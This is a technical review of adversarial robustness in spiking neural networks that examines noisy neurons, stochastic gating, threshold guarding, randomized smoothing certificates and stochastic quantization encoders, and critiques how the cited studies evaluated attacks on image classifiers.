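Ma and colleagues compared noisy and deterministic versions of deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using s = 0.3 and no adversarial training. They attacked the networks with FGSM and with a 30-step optimisation that limits the overall change to the image (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. The noisy networks were consistently more accurate under both attacks. Ma and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't state the accuracies.

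They do not mention averaging the attack's gradient over several runs, so the FGSM results may overstate the robustness of the noisy networks. The 30-step attack is somewhat better evidence because its optimiser, Adam, combines the gradients of recent steps, which averages out part of the noise.

The backward passes also differed, because the surrogate for the deterministic networks corresponds to s = 0.71. If the attacks used the same backward passes as training, a neuron one unit from the threshold contributed a factor about 40 times larger to the gradient in the deterministic network. The attacker may therefore have had a more useful gradient against the deterministic networks, regardless of any difference in robustness.

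The study does report results for random damage. The table shows the accuracy of a 19-layer network on the CIFAR10-DVS event-camera recordings, with s = 0.2 in the noisy version.

| Random damage | Deterministic | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Flip each neuron's output with probability 1% | 69.7% | 72.9% |
| Flip each neuron's output with probability 4% | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| Drop 5% of input events | 60.1% | 65.7% |
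| Drop 25% of input events | 17.7% | 25.3% |

Ma and colleagues report that the noisy network's lead at a flip probability of 4% is 46.3% in relative terms, or 18.7 percentage points, which is still large. This would be expected, since membrane noise flips some outputs at random throughout training and the network learns to cope with such flips. The benefit was less consistent when input events were dropped, which is less like the noise in training. With another architecture and training method, dropping 25% of the events left the deterministic network at 29.3% and the noisy one at 29.1%. Tolerance of random damage is also weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

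### A stability theorem whose condition fails

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why noise should help. They consider two copies of a layer that receive the same input and the same noise, but start with slightly different potentials. Their theorem bounds the rate at which the difference, e, grows or shrinks. For the noisy LIF neuron, they conclude that the rate is at most

−1/τ − s²/2

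where τ is the membrane's time constant. Without noise the rate is −1/τ. A more negative rate means that the difference disappears faster, so noise seems to speed up recovery.

But the theorem has a condition. Let Δg be the difference between the noise terms of the two copies. The theorem requires

‖Δg‖ ≥ s·‖e‖

The random number that the noisy LIF neuron adds to its potential does not depend on the potential's value. Both copies therefore receive the same noise, so Δg is zero and the condition fails for every non-zero e unless s is also zero.

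The noise cancels when both copies receive the same amount. For example, if their potentials are 0.6 and 0.7, the decay is 0.5, and there is no new input, the next potentials are 0.30 and 0.35 without noise. With noise of +0.2 added to both, they are 0.50 and 0.55. The difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05 in both cases, and it keeps halving at every step until a copy fires, whatever the noise level. The theorem could apply to noise that grows in proportion to the potential, but Ma and colleagues did not use such noise in their networks.

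Even a valid version of the theorem would cover only a one-time disturbance. With direct encoding, an altered pixel affects the network at every step. If it adds 0.1 to a neuron's input each time, the difference in the neuron's membrane potential grows from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175, approaching 0.2, with or without noise. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect noisy LIF neurons to withstand attacks better. The argument about sensitivity near the threshold does not depend on the theorem.

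### Random gates between deterministic neurons

Randomness can also be added between neurons. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks with Stochastic Gating Mechanisms*, keep the deterministic LIF neuron but put a random gate on its output. At each time step, the gate opens with probability P and lets any spike through. Otherwise, it deletes the spike. The gate is modeled on synapses, which do not transmit every spike.

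Ding and colleagues prove two bounds on the damage an attack can do. One limits the expected change in the loss, to a first approximation, by a quantity proportional to the sum of the opening probabilities. The other concerns the number of spikes that differ between a clean and an attacked run. For one layer, it has the form

expected differences after ≤ expected differences before · (T·ρ/ϑ²)·ΣP + C

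where T is the number of time steps, ρ depends on the weights, ϑ is the threshold, and C is a constant. Lowering the opening probabilities lowers both bounds.

The bounds are too loose to predict how robust a network will be. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, eight time steps, ρ = 1, ϑ = 1 and gates that open 90% of the time, the factor is 7,200. The second bound therefore allows one altered spike to cause at least 7,200 differences, out of a possible 8,000. The gates delete genuine spikes as often as altered ones. If every gate were closed, no attack could change the output, but the network could not classify anything. Training could compensate for the deleted spikes with larger weights, which would increase ρ.

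Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100 includes gated versions of VGG-11, an 11-layer network. The attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Training | Gates | Clean | FGSM | Seven steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 71.4% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 70.4% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial | No | 66.3% | 17.2% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial | Yes | 66.4% | 23.5% | 14.4% |
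| Regularised adversarial | No | 67.8% | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Regularised adversarial | Yes | 62.3% | 33.4% | 23.2% |

Gates alone barely help against PGD, but combined with adversarial training they add 6 to 12 percentage points of accuracy. However, Wang and colleagues trained the ungated networks themselves and took the gated results from the earlier study, so the two sets of networks may differ in more than the gates. Seven steps of PGD is also a weak test of a network that fires randomly.

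### Pairing noise with a margin

Wang and colleagues combine noisy neurons with a penalty that keeps potentials away from the threshold, and call the method threshold guarding. For each neuron, the penalty is

max(0, m − |u − ϑ|)

where m is the desired margin. It is zero outside the margin and grows as the potential approaches the threshold. The weight of the penalty starts near zero and rises during training, because a strong penalty at the start prevents the network from learning well. In their measurements, the full method reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

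Some neurons stay close to the threshold anyway, because moving them would raise the loss too much. Wang and colleagues add the noise to protect these neurons. They use a noise variance of 0.4 (s is about 0.63), a threshold of 1 and four time steps.

The penalty and the noise can work against each other. If the penalty moves a deterministic neuron from the threshold to a distance of 0.5, the neuron is protected from any shift smaller than 0.5. With s = 0.63, the same move lowers a noisy neuron's sensitivity only from 0.63 to 0.46, so small shifts can still affect it.

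Wang and colleagues tested each part separately on CIFAR-100 with VGG-11. The rows with noise alone isolate the effect of random firing.

| Training | Added | Clean | FGSM | RFGSM | 40 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 71.4% | 5.9% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Penalty | 64.3% | 17.1% | 25.9% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary | Noise | 70.6% | 8.1% | 31.7% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | Both | 66.9% | 21.5% | 39.1% | 0.5% |
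| Regularised adversarial | Nothing | 67.8% | 20.9% | 46.2% | 6.9% |
| Regularised adversarial | Penalty | 61.4% | 26.2% | 42.7% | 6.2% |
| Regularised adversarial | Noise | 68.1% | 25.2% | 50.1% | 9.1% |
| Regularised adversarial | Both | 63.3% | 33.8% | 50.8% | 9.3% |

With ordinary training, noise gives a little protection against one-step attacks and almost none against PGD. With regularised adversarial training, noise raises accuracy under PGD from 6.9% to 9.1% without lowering clean accuracy. The penalty lowers clean accuracy by about six points and does not help against PGD in this case.

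The gain of 2.2 points is the best evidence in this study that random firing itself helps, but this evidence is weak. Wang and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over several runs in this experiment, so the attack may have had a worse gradient against the noisy network. Their results also vary between experiments. In their main comparison, ordinary training with both the penalty and noise gave 17.2% under FGSM on the same dataset and architecture, compared with 21.5% in the table above. This difference of 4.3 points is larger than the gain from noise, although different penalty weights might explain it.

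### A lead that shrinks with more attack steps

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues did average the gradient, over three runs. They compared threshold guarding with the method from *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (Liu, Bu and colleagues, 2024), which trains a deterministic network to have sparser gradients. Both methods used WRN-16 models for CIFAR-100 and included adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under APGD.

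| Attack steps | Adversarial training only | With sparse gradients | With threshold guarding | Lead of threshold guarding over sparse gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.34% | 14.48% | 18.93% | 4.45 points |
| 10 | 6.85% | 12.78% | 14.32% | 1.54 points |
| 20 | 4.34% | 8.83% | 9.71% | 0.88 points |
| 40 | 3.62% | 7.20% | 7.53% | 0.33 points |

Under a version of PGD that aims at several wrong classes, the lead similarly fell from 4.35 points at seven steps to 0.07 at 40. This would be expected if noise slows the attack more than it limits the damage. Averaging over three runs still leaves a lot of noise in the gradient, which more steps gradually make up for. With more runs per step, the small remaining lead could disappear or reverse.

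A result on CIFAR10-DVS also suggests that noise interfered with the attacks. Under PGD, the accuracy of a network with adversarial training and threshold guarding rose from 48.1% at 10 steps to 48.8% at 30, then fell to 46.2% at 50. A longer attack with a reliable gradient should not leave accuracy higher, though the rise is small and could be due to chance.

### A retest with stronger attacks

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested several defences while evaluating their own random input encoder in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*. They ran attacks using several surrogates and the gradient based on firing rates, and reported accuracy under the strongest attack. The table sets their results for WRN-16 on CIFAR-10 with direct encoding beside those of Wang and colleagues. Both studies allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.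 Threshold guarding here does not include adversarial training.

| Training | RFGSM, 2026 original | RFGSM, retest | Ten steps of PGD, 2026 original | Ten steps of PGD, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.21% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 74.31% | 18.87% | 17.45% | 18.64% |
| Regularised adversarial | 75.89% | 21.14% | 19.81% | 20.45% |
| Threshold guarding | 71.38% | 0.18% | 6.14% | 0.18% |

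The two RFGSM tests behind the fall from 71.38% to 0.18% are not comparable. The adversarially trained networks also lost more than 50 points, so the retest evidently used a much stronger form of the attack. In the retest, RFGSM did almost exactly as much damage as ten steps of PGD, which is surprising for an attack with a single gradient step.

The PGD results are a fairer comparison. The two adversarially trained networks did slightly better in the retest than in the original, while threshold guarding fell from 6.14% to 0.18%. On CIFAR-100, with the same architecture and ten steps of PGD, threshold guarding also fell, from 1.84% to 0.22%, while adversarial training rose from 9.22% to 10.92%.

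A better choice of surrogate could explain this, because the penalty, like the one in *MPD-SGR*, moves potentials out of the range of a narrow surrogate. In the original study, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already only 0.45% after 40 steps of PGD. After the retest, it is hard to argue that threshold guarding alone provides useful robustness.

The set-ups differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues used four time steps and 300 passes through the training data, while Liu and colleagues used eight time steps and 200 passes. The inner attack in adversarial training had two steps in the original and five in the retest. The extra steps might have helped the adversarially trained networks.

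More importantly, the retested neurons may not have been noisy at all. Liu and colleagues describe threshold guarding only as a constraint on membrane potentials. The only setting they list for it is the penalty's maximum weight, which is the same as in the original study, and they do not mention membrane noise. If they left the noise out, the retest shows that the penalty fails on its own but does not test random firing. If they included it, the defense failed almost completely even with noise of s = 0.63. The clean accuracies in the two studies are very close, at 89.0% and 88.8%, but they do not show whether noise was included, because the number of time steps also affects clean accuracy.

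Liu and colleagues also did not retest the strongest networks from the original study, which combined regularised adversarial training with threshold guarding. Wang and colleagues reported 33.1% accuracy for these networks under 40 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.2% without threshold guarding.

### Noise in training or noise in use

A noisy network is random both while it learns and while it classifies. Any gain in robustness could come only from the randomness during training, in which case the finished network would not need to be random.

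Ding, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks*, trained deterministic neurons on images with added Gaussian noise. Each is an LIF neuron with an extra trainable factor that adjusts the leak at each time step. The table compares their results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 with those for noisy neurons, all without adversarial training.

| Neurons and training | Clean | FGSM | 40 steps of PGD |
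|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic LIF, clean images | 72.5% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Deterministic, adjustable leak, clean images | 70.8% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Deterministic, adjustable leak, noisy images | 70.8% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| Noisy LIF, clean images | 70.6% | 8.1% | 0.1% |

The deterministic network trained on noisy images did about as well as the network with random firing. Part of the deterministic network's gain came from the adjustable leak, and it ran for eight time steps instead of four. Even so, random firing is not necessary for a gain of this size.

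Ding and colleagues also try to reduce the effect of an attack in a different way. In the sensitivity formula, noise changes the density that multiplies Δu. Their method instead trains the network to make Δu smaller. It compares the clean and perturbed versions of each training image and penalises the squared difference in membrane potential in the last layer of spiking neurons, ignoring resets. The difference follows

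e(t) = λ·e(t − 1) + W·Δx(t)

where λ is the leak factor, W contains the weights, and Δx(t) is the change in the layer's input spikes. Ignoring resets keeps e from jumping whenever one version fires and the other does not.

With adversarial training and the weight penalty from *SNN-RAT*, this deterministic method reached 31.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD, using WRN-16, while threshold guarding with regularised adversarial training reached 33.1%. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-11, the deterministic method reached 17.8%, compared with 8.9% for threshold guarding. Ding and colleagues trained on perturbations of up to 4/255, twice as large as those Wang and colleagues used, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the neurons. Both studies could also have overestimated robustness. Ding and colleagues, for example, attacked their networks using only the triangular surrogate from training.

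A direct test would be to train a network with noisy neurons and then measure its robustness with the noise on and off, attacking the noisy version with gradients averaged over many random runs. If both versions were equally robust, the benefit would come from training. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report this test.

### The missing comparison under a spike budget

None of these studies compares a GLM network with a deterministic network when an attacker can change the same number of input spikes in each. Bagheri and colleagues varied the encoding, decoding and training in their 2018 experiments, but always used GLM neurons. Ma and colleagues set aside an earlier GLM-type model because it does not scale to deep networks.

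The closest result comes from the CIFAR10-DVS experiments of Wang and colleagues, who also attacked the events the camera records. The attack succeeded on 44.3% of inputs for a deterministic network with adversarial training and on 31.0% when they added threshold guarding. The difference is substantial, but the second network had both noise and the margin penalty, and it used noisy LIF neurons rather than GLM neurons.

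The outcome of a direct comparison is hard to guess, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a correct decision depends on one output neuron firing at a particular step, and the attack lowers that neuron's potential, measured from the threshold, by 2.

| Potential before and after the attack | Deterministic neuron is right | GLM neuron is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → −1 | 100% → 0% | 73% → 27% |
| 3 → 1 | 100% → 100% | 95% → 73% |

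In the first case, random firing makes an error likely instead of certain. In the second, it causes errors that the deterministic neuron would not make. Taking a majority vote over many runs of the GLM neuron would almost remove both differences, because the vote depends only on whether the firing probability is above or below one half. The result could therefore depend on whether single runs or votes are scored.

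A simple experiment would show how random firing alone affects accuracy under attack. In a single-layer GLM network without feedback kernels, the potentials depend only on the input spikes and the weights. A researcher could therefore train the network once, then make its firing curve steeper until the neurons are practically deterministic, without changing any potential. The researcher would then run the greedy attack separately on each version, with the same number of flips, and compare the accuracies.

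## Random input spikes and certified robustness

A network of deterministic neurons still behaves randomly if its encoder draws new input spikes every time it receives an image. An attacker who changes pixels can then only shift the spike probabilities, which makes it possible to prove that some small changes to an image cannot alter the network's average prediction. The random encoding does not limit an attacker who edits the spikes after they are drawn.

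### What a pixel attack does to random spikes

In work on deep networks, the spike probability usually equals the pixel's brightness, so a pixel of brightness 0.8 fires with probability 0.8 at each step. The encoder draws a random number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and emits a spike if r is less than 0.8. Suppose an attacker raises the brightness by 8/255, to 0.831. If the encoder used the same random numbers for both images, the two spike trains would differ at a given step only if r fell between 0.8 and 0.831, which has probability 0.031. They would be identical over eight steps with probability (1 − 8/255)⁸, or about 0.77.

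Most individual pixels therefore show no trace of the attack. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker can change all of them. Even if the same random numbers were used to encode the clean and attacked images, about 96 input spikes would differ at each step.

In practice the encoder draws new random numbers each time. In *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025) calculated that two encodings of the same unaltered CIFAR-10 image differ at an average of 994 of the 3,072 positions per step. The encoder's noise changes about ten times as many spikes as the attack does, but these random changes tend to cancel out, while the attacker's can all push in the same direction.

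For example, a neuron in the first layer of a convolutional network might have 27 inputs, with weights of equal size w. The attack can shift its expected input by 0.85w per step. The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.1w, so this shift is 0.4 standard deviations. Averaging over eight steps reduces the noise by a factor of √8, which makes the shift 1.1 standard deviations.

More time steps should therefore raise clean accuracy and lower robustness. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024) observed both effects on CIFAR-10 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*. Going from four time steps to eight raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 83.8% and lowered accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack from 37.4% to 32.5%.

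### Averaging the prediction

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose output changes gradually. Let f(z) be a classifier's score for some class, between 0 and 1, on a random version z of the image x. The smoothed classifier uses the average score

g(x) = E[f(z)]

and picks the class with the highest average. A small change to x only slightly changes the probability of each z, so g cannot jump even if f does. If the leading class is far enough ahead, no change below a certain size can overturn the decision. A proof of this for a particular image is a certificate, and the permitted size is the certified radius.

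The usual version adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. If the two highest average scores are p_A and p_B, the decision is safe against every change δ with

‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), smoothing has so far worked on larger datasets and models than methods that analyse the network itself, and has given better certified accuracy. The drawback is computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, put the typical cost at tens of thousands of noisy runs per input.

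Mukhoty and colleagues noticed that rate encoding already randomises a network's input. Averaging the network's predictions over many encodings gives a smoothed classifier, with random zeros and ones in place of Gaussian noise.

### How far the average can move

With one time step, the bound takes only a few lines. For any one pixel, let A be the average score of a class when the pixel spikes and B the average when it does not. If the pixel's brightness is x₁, then

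g(x) = x₁·A + (1 − x₁)·B

The slope with respect to x₁ is A − B, which lies between −1 and 1 because both averages lie between 0 and 1. Changing the pixel by δ₁ therefore changes the score by at most |δ₁|, and changing many pixels changes it by at most the sum of their changes, ‖δ‖₁. The leading class can lose this much while the runner-up gains as much, so the decision is safe if

‖δ‖₁ < (p_A − p_B)/2

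With average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.4, or 102 grey levels in total. The attacker could change one colour value by 102 levels or 102 values by one level each.

For T time steps, Mukhoty and colleagues prove that the slope is at most T·3^(T−1), which gives a radius of

(p_A − p_B) / (2T·3^(T−1))

With four steps, this divides the one-step radius by 108, so the radius in the example falls from 102 grey levels to less than one. Mukhoty and colleagues suggest that a tighter bound may be possible.

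A short argument does give one. Treat a pixel's T random draws as T separate pixels, each with its own spike probability. The slope with respect to each probability is between −1 and 1, as before. Changing the real pixel's brightness changes all T probabilities by the same amount, so the slopes add up to at most T. The radius is therefore

(p_A − p_B) / (2T)

which is 27 times larger than the published one for four steps. No smaller constant than T works for every network. If a network outputs 1 whenever a certain pixel spikes at least once, its average output is 1 − (1 − x)^T, and the slope at x = 0 is exactly T.

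### Certified accuracy in practice

The average has no simple formula in a deep network, so Mukhoty and colleagues estimate it. They run the network ten times to pick a class, then 100 more times to count how often that class wins. They use the count to compute a 99% confidence lower bound, p, on the class's true probability of winning. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p, so the published radius is (p − 0.5)/(T·3^(T−1)).

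The table shows the share of test images that such networks classified correctly with at least the given radius. The networks used four time steps and ordinary training. Each radius is the total number of grey levels over the whole image. The second column applies the tighter bound to the same counts. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Radius, published bound | Radius, tighter bound | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
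|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 6.4 | 72.5% | 51.4% |
| 0.47 | 12.8 | 67.6% | 46.7% |
| 0.71 | 19.1 | 60.3% | 41.0% |
| 0.94 | 25.5 | 49.7% | 33.5% |
| 1.06 | 28.7 | 37.0% | 24.5% |

The last row requires all 100 runs to agree, because even full agreement supports a lower limit of only 0.955. Grey levels are whole numbers, so the first four published radii permit no actual change to an image, and the fifth permits a change of one level in one colour value.

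Even the tighter bound is far below the usual attack budget. With four steps, it can never certify more than about 32 levels of total change, while changing all 3,072 values by eight levels adds up to 24,576. The certificates therefore cannot explain why these networks keep 37% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, a figure that depends on how strong the attack was.

The certificate also applies only to the average prediction, so a single run can still give a wrong answer on a certified image. Running the network 110 times per image would use up much of the energy that a spiking network is meant to save.

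### Gaussian noise in place of random spikes

In *RSC-SNN*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to the image, clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, and feed the same noisy image to a deterministic network at every time step. Drawing fresh noise at each step improved robustness less, as one would expect if the noise averages out over time.

They describe rate encoding and randomized smoothing as conceptually equivalent because both leave the average input unchanged and produce similar-looking encoded images. The equivalence is loose. Rate encoding gives a pixel of brightness x a variance of x(1 − x), which is 0.25 for mid-grey and zero for black or white, while their Gaussian noise has the same variance everywhere before clipping. Matching the average input also does not limit the damage a worst-case change can do.

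Wu and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified radii. The Gaussian formula would apply to their network's average prediction. Changing every CIFAR-10 colour value by 8/255 gives ‖δ‖₂ = 1.74. With a noise variance of 0.5, the formula covers this change if the network predicts the leading class in at least 99.3% of noisy runs. Establishing that with 99% confidence would take about 660 runs that all predict that class. With a variance of 0.1, the network could predict another class in only about two runs in 100 million. Strong Gaussian noise could therefore certify some images against the standard attack, which the bound for random spikes cannot do.

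The table shows their measured results for a five-layer network on CIFAR-10. PGD used seven steps at 8/255. In the last column, the attacker averaged gradients over several noisy runs.

| Input | Clean | PGD | PGD, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Rate | 83.2% | 22.2% | – |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 80.3% | 37.3% | 28.7% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.5 | 78.7% | 58.9% | 48.9% |

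The rate-encoded network ran for 16 steps and the others for eight, which probably put rate encoding at a disadvantage. Averaging the gradients lowered accuracy by nine to ten points. Wu and colleagues take the remaining accuracy as evidence that the defence withstands this attack, but they do not say how many runs they averaged or whether averaging more would have lowered it further.

### Certificates for deterministic networks

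Another way to certify a network is to follow a range of inputs through it. In *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted two such methods to LIF neurons. One of them, S-IBP, is based on interval bound propagation and computes lower and upper limits for every potential and spike, moving forward through the layers and time steps.

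For example, a neuron may have a threshold of 1, a decay of 0.9 and a hard reset to zero. One input, with weight 0.7, certainly spikes. The attacker decides whether two others, with weights 0.4 and −0.3, also spike. The potential then lies between 0.4 and 1.1, so the neuron may or may not fire. If it fires, its potential resets to zero. If it stays silent, S-IBP uses only the threshold of 1 as an upper bound on the potential, so after decay the range carried forward for both cases is 0 to 0.9. The only values that can occur are 0, 0.36, 0.63 and 0.72. With the same inputs at the next step, the computed range widens to between 0.4 and 2.0.

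S-CROWN gets tighter limits by working backwards from the output. It encloses each uncertain threshold between two straight lines. In the example, the spike lies between 0 and (u − 0.4)/0.6, where u is the potential. Combining these lines through all layers gives a lower limit on the output as a linear function of the input. If the correct class is guaranteed to score higher than every other class for every input in the range, no attack within that range can succeed. Unlike smoothing, this method needs no sampling and leaves no chance of error.

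Random encoding breaks this guarantee. Liang and colleagues encode the darkest and brightest permitted versions of an image with the same random numbers, so only a few input spikes are uncertain. In use, the encoder draws new random numbers and could produce almost any spike pattern. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee robustness for such images. For event-camera data, they pick the uncertain entries at random before computing the limits, so the result does not cover an attacker who changes other entries.

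They use the limits mainly as a training loss, then measure robustness with a surrogate-gradient attack on 300 images per dataset. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, training with this loss cut the error rate under the strongest attack tested from 50.7% to 13.0%, while the clean-image error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the error rate under attack fell from 52.3% to 34.3%, and the clean-image error rate rose from 10.3% to 16.7%.

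The limits loosen with every time step, so Liang and colleagues trained with three steps instead of ten. Each pass through the data still took 7.7 times as long as in ordinary training. Their results are encouraging, but they measured error rates under only one attack, so the results have the same weakness as the other measured results.

### Rounding pixels at random

Direct encoding has no noise and rate encoding has a lot. Liu and colleagues, who also ran the retest of threshold guarding, designed an encoder that covers the range between them. Their stochastic quantization encoding divides the brightness scale into N equal intervals and rounds each pixel at random to one of the two nearest levels:

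- to ⌈xN⌉/N with probability p = xN − ⌊xN⌋
- to ⌊xN⌋/N with probability 1 − p

The symbols ⌊ ⌋ and ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding down and up to a whole number. The encoder repeats the draw at every time step. A pixel already on a level keeps its value. With N = 2, a pixel of brightness 0.8 becomes 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, so its average value is still 0.8.

The two possible values are 1/N apart, so the variance is p(1 − p)/N². This is largest when p = 1/2, which gives the bound

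variance ≤ 1/(4N²)

With N = 1, the only levels are 0 and 1, and the method is the same as rate encoding. As N grows, the method approaches direct encoding, and N = 255 reproduces every grey level exactly. Increasing N from 1 to 2 cuts the largest possible variance from 0.25 to 0.0625.

After rounding, an attack that shifts a colour value by 8/255 still shifts its expected value by 8/255 for any N. With shared random numbers and N = 2, the attack usually changes the value with probability 0.063 per step, twice as often as under rate encoding, but each change is half as large. The noise that might hide this shift gets weaker as N increases.

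The smoothing argument extends to this encoder. Between two levels, the average score is linear in the brightness, with a slope of at most N per time step. The certified radius is therefore (p_A − p_B)/(2NT). With N = 2 and T = 8 time steps, it is at most 1/32, or just under eight grey levels summed over the whole image. The radius shrinks to zero as the encoder approaches direct encoding.

### Comparing the encoders under attack

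Liu and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with each encoder, using eight time steps and no adversarial training. The quantized version uses N = 2. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. For the transferred attack, they computed the altered images on a direct-encoding network with the same architecture but different initial weights.

| Encoding | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
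|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.85% | 0.00% | 7.38% |
| Quantized | 87.36% | 6.36% | 62.65% |
| Rate | 81.67% | 14.66% | 62.89% |

Quantization lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points, compared with 9.2 for rate encoding, and is almost as robust to the transferred attack. But this attack is easier for both random encoders to withstand, because it was generated on a network that uses direct encoding. Mukhoty and colleagues showed in 2024 how much such a mismatch matters by running PGD separately for each assumed encoder.

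| Encoder assumed by the attack | Accuracy with direct encoding | Accuracy with rate encoding |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.2% | 79.6% |
| Direct | 0.1% | 76.2% |
| Rate | 85.1% | 37.4% |

The network with direct encoding fails under an attack designed for it but keeps 85% accuracy under one designed for rate encoding. High accuracy under an attack designed for another encoder is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A fairer transfer test would generate the adversarial images using a separately trained network with the same random encoder.

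The white-box results have a different problem, which is that APGD is usually a stronger attack than PGD but was weaker here. When each attack ran for ten steps, the quantized network scored 16.82% under APGD and 9.43% under PGD. The table for VGG-11 shows the same pattern after adversarial training.

| Training | Encoding | PGD, 10 steps | APGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Direct | 17.18% | 14.60% | 14.06% |
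| Adversarial | Quantized | 24.94% | 34.37% | 20.80% |
| Regularised adversarial | Direct | 19.05% | 17.31% | 13.15% |
| Regularised adversarial | Quantized | 30.22% | 43.41% | 24.05% |

APGD is a stronger attack than PGD with direct encoding but a weaker one with random encoding. This is probably because APGD uses the measured loss to choose its step size and its best image so far. If each loss is measured on a single random encoding, chance can make a mediocre image look like the best one. Among ten equally damaging images, the highest measured loss is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high. APGD may then return to such an image and shorten its steps too early, while PGD continues from its current image with the same step size.

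A 16-layer network with direct encoding and ordinary training scored exactly 10.00% under APGD but 0.00% under PGD, and the APGD figure also looks wrong. A network that gave the same answer for every image would score 10% on ten equally common classes, so the APGD attack or its evaluation may have failed.

Averaging gradients over several encodings would reduce the noise, but Liu and colleagues do not mention doing this in the main text or the appendix. In the backward pass through the encoder, they treat the random rounding as if it left each pixel unchanged. This gives the attacker a usable gradient, but it still varies from one random encoding to the next.

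The 2025 study by Mukhoty and colleagues suggests that averaging over repeated runs could substantially change measured robustness. They reduced the noise of rate encoding by subtracting the average image and allowing negative spikes for pixels darker than average. On CIFAR-10, this signed encoding raised clean accuracy from 78.8% to 82.1% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 38.9% to 36.9%, so the noisier ordinary encoding seemed two points more robust. They then classified each image by the average of ten runs and let the attacker target the same average. Clean accuracy rose for both encodings, but accuracy under PGD fell to 33.3% with ordinary rate encoding and 33.0% with signed encoding, which reduced the gap to 0.3 points.

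Under 50 steps of PGD, quantization beats direct encoding by 6.7 points with adversarial training and by 10.9 with the regularised version. Wu and colleagues' networks lost nine to ten points when attacked with averaged gradients, so a similar loss here could erase most or all of that lead. Liu and colleagues could test this by repeating the 50-step attack and increasing the number of encodings per step until accuracy stops falling.
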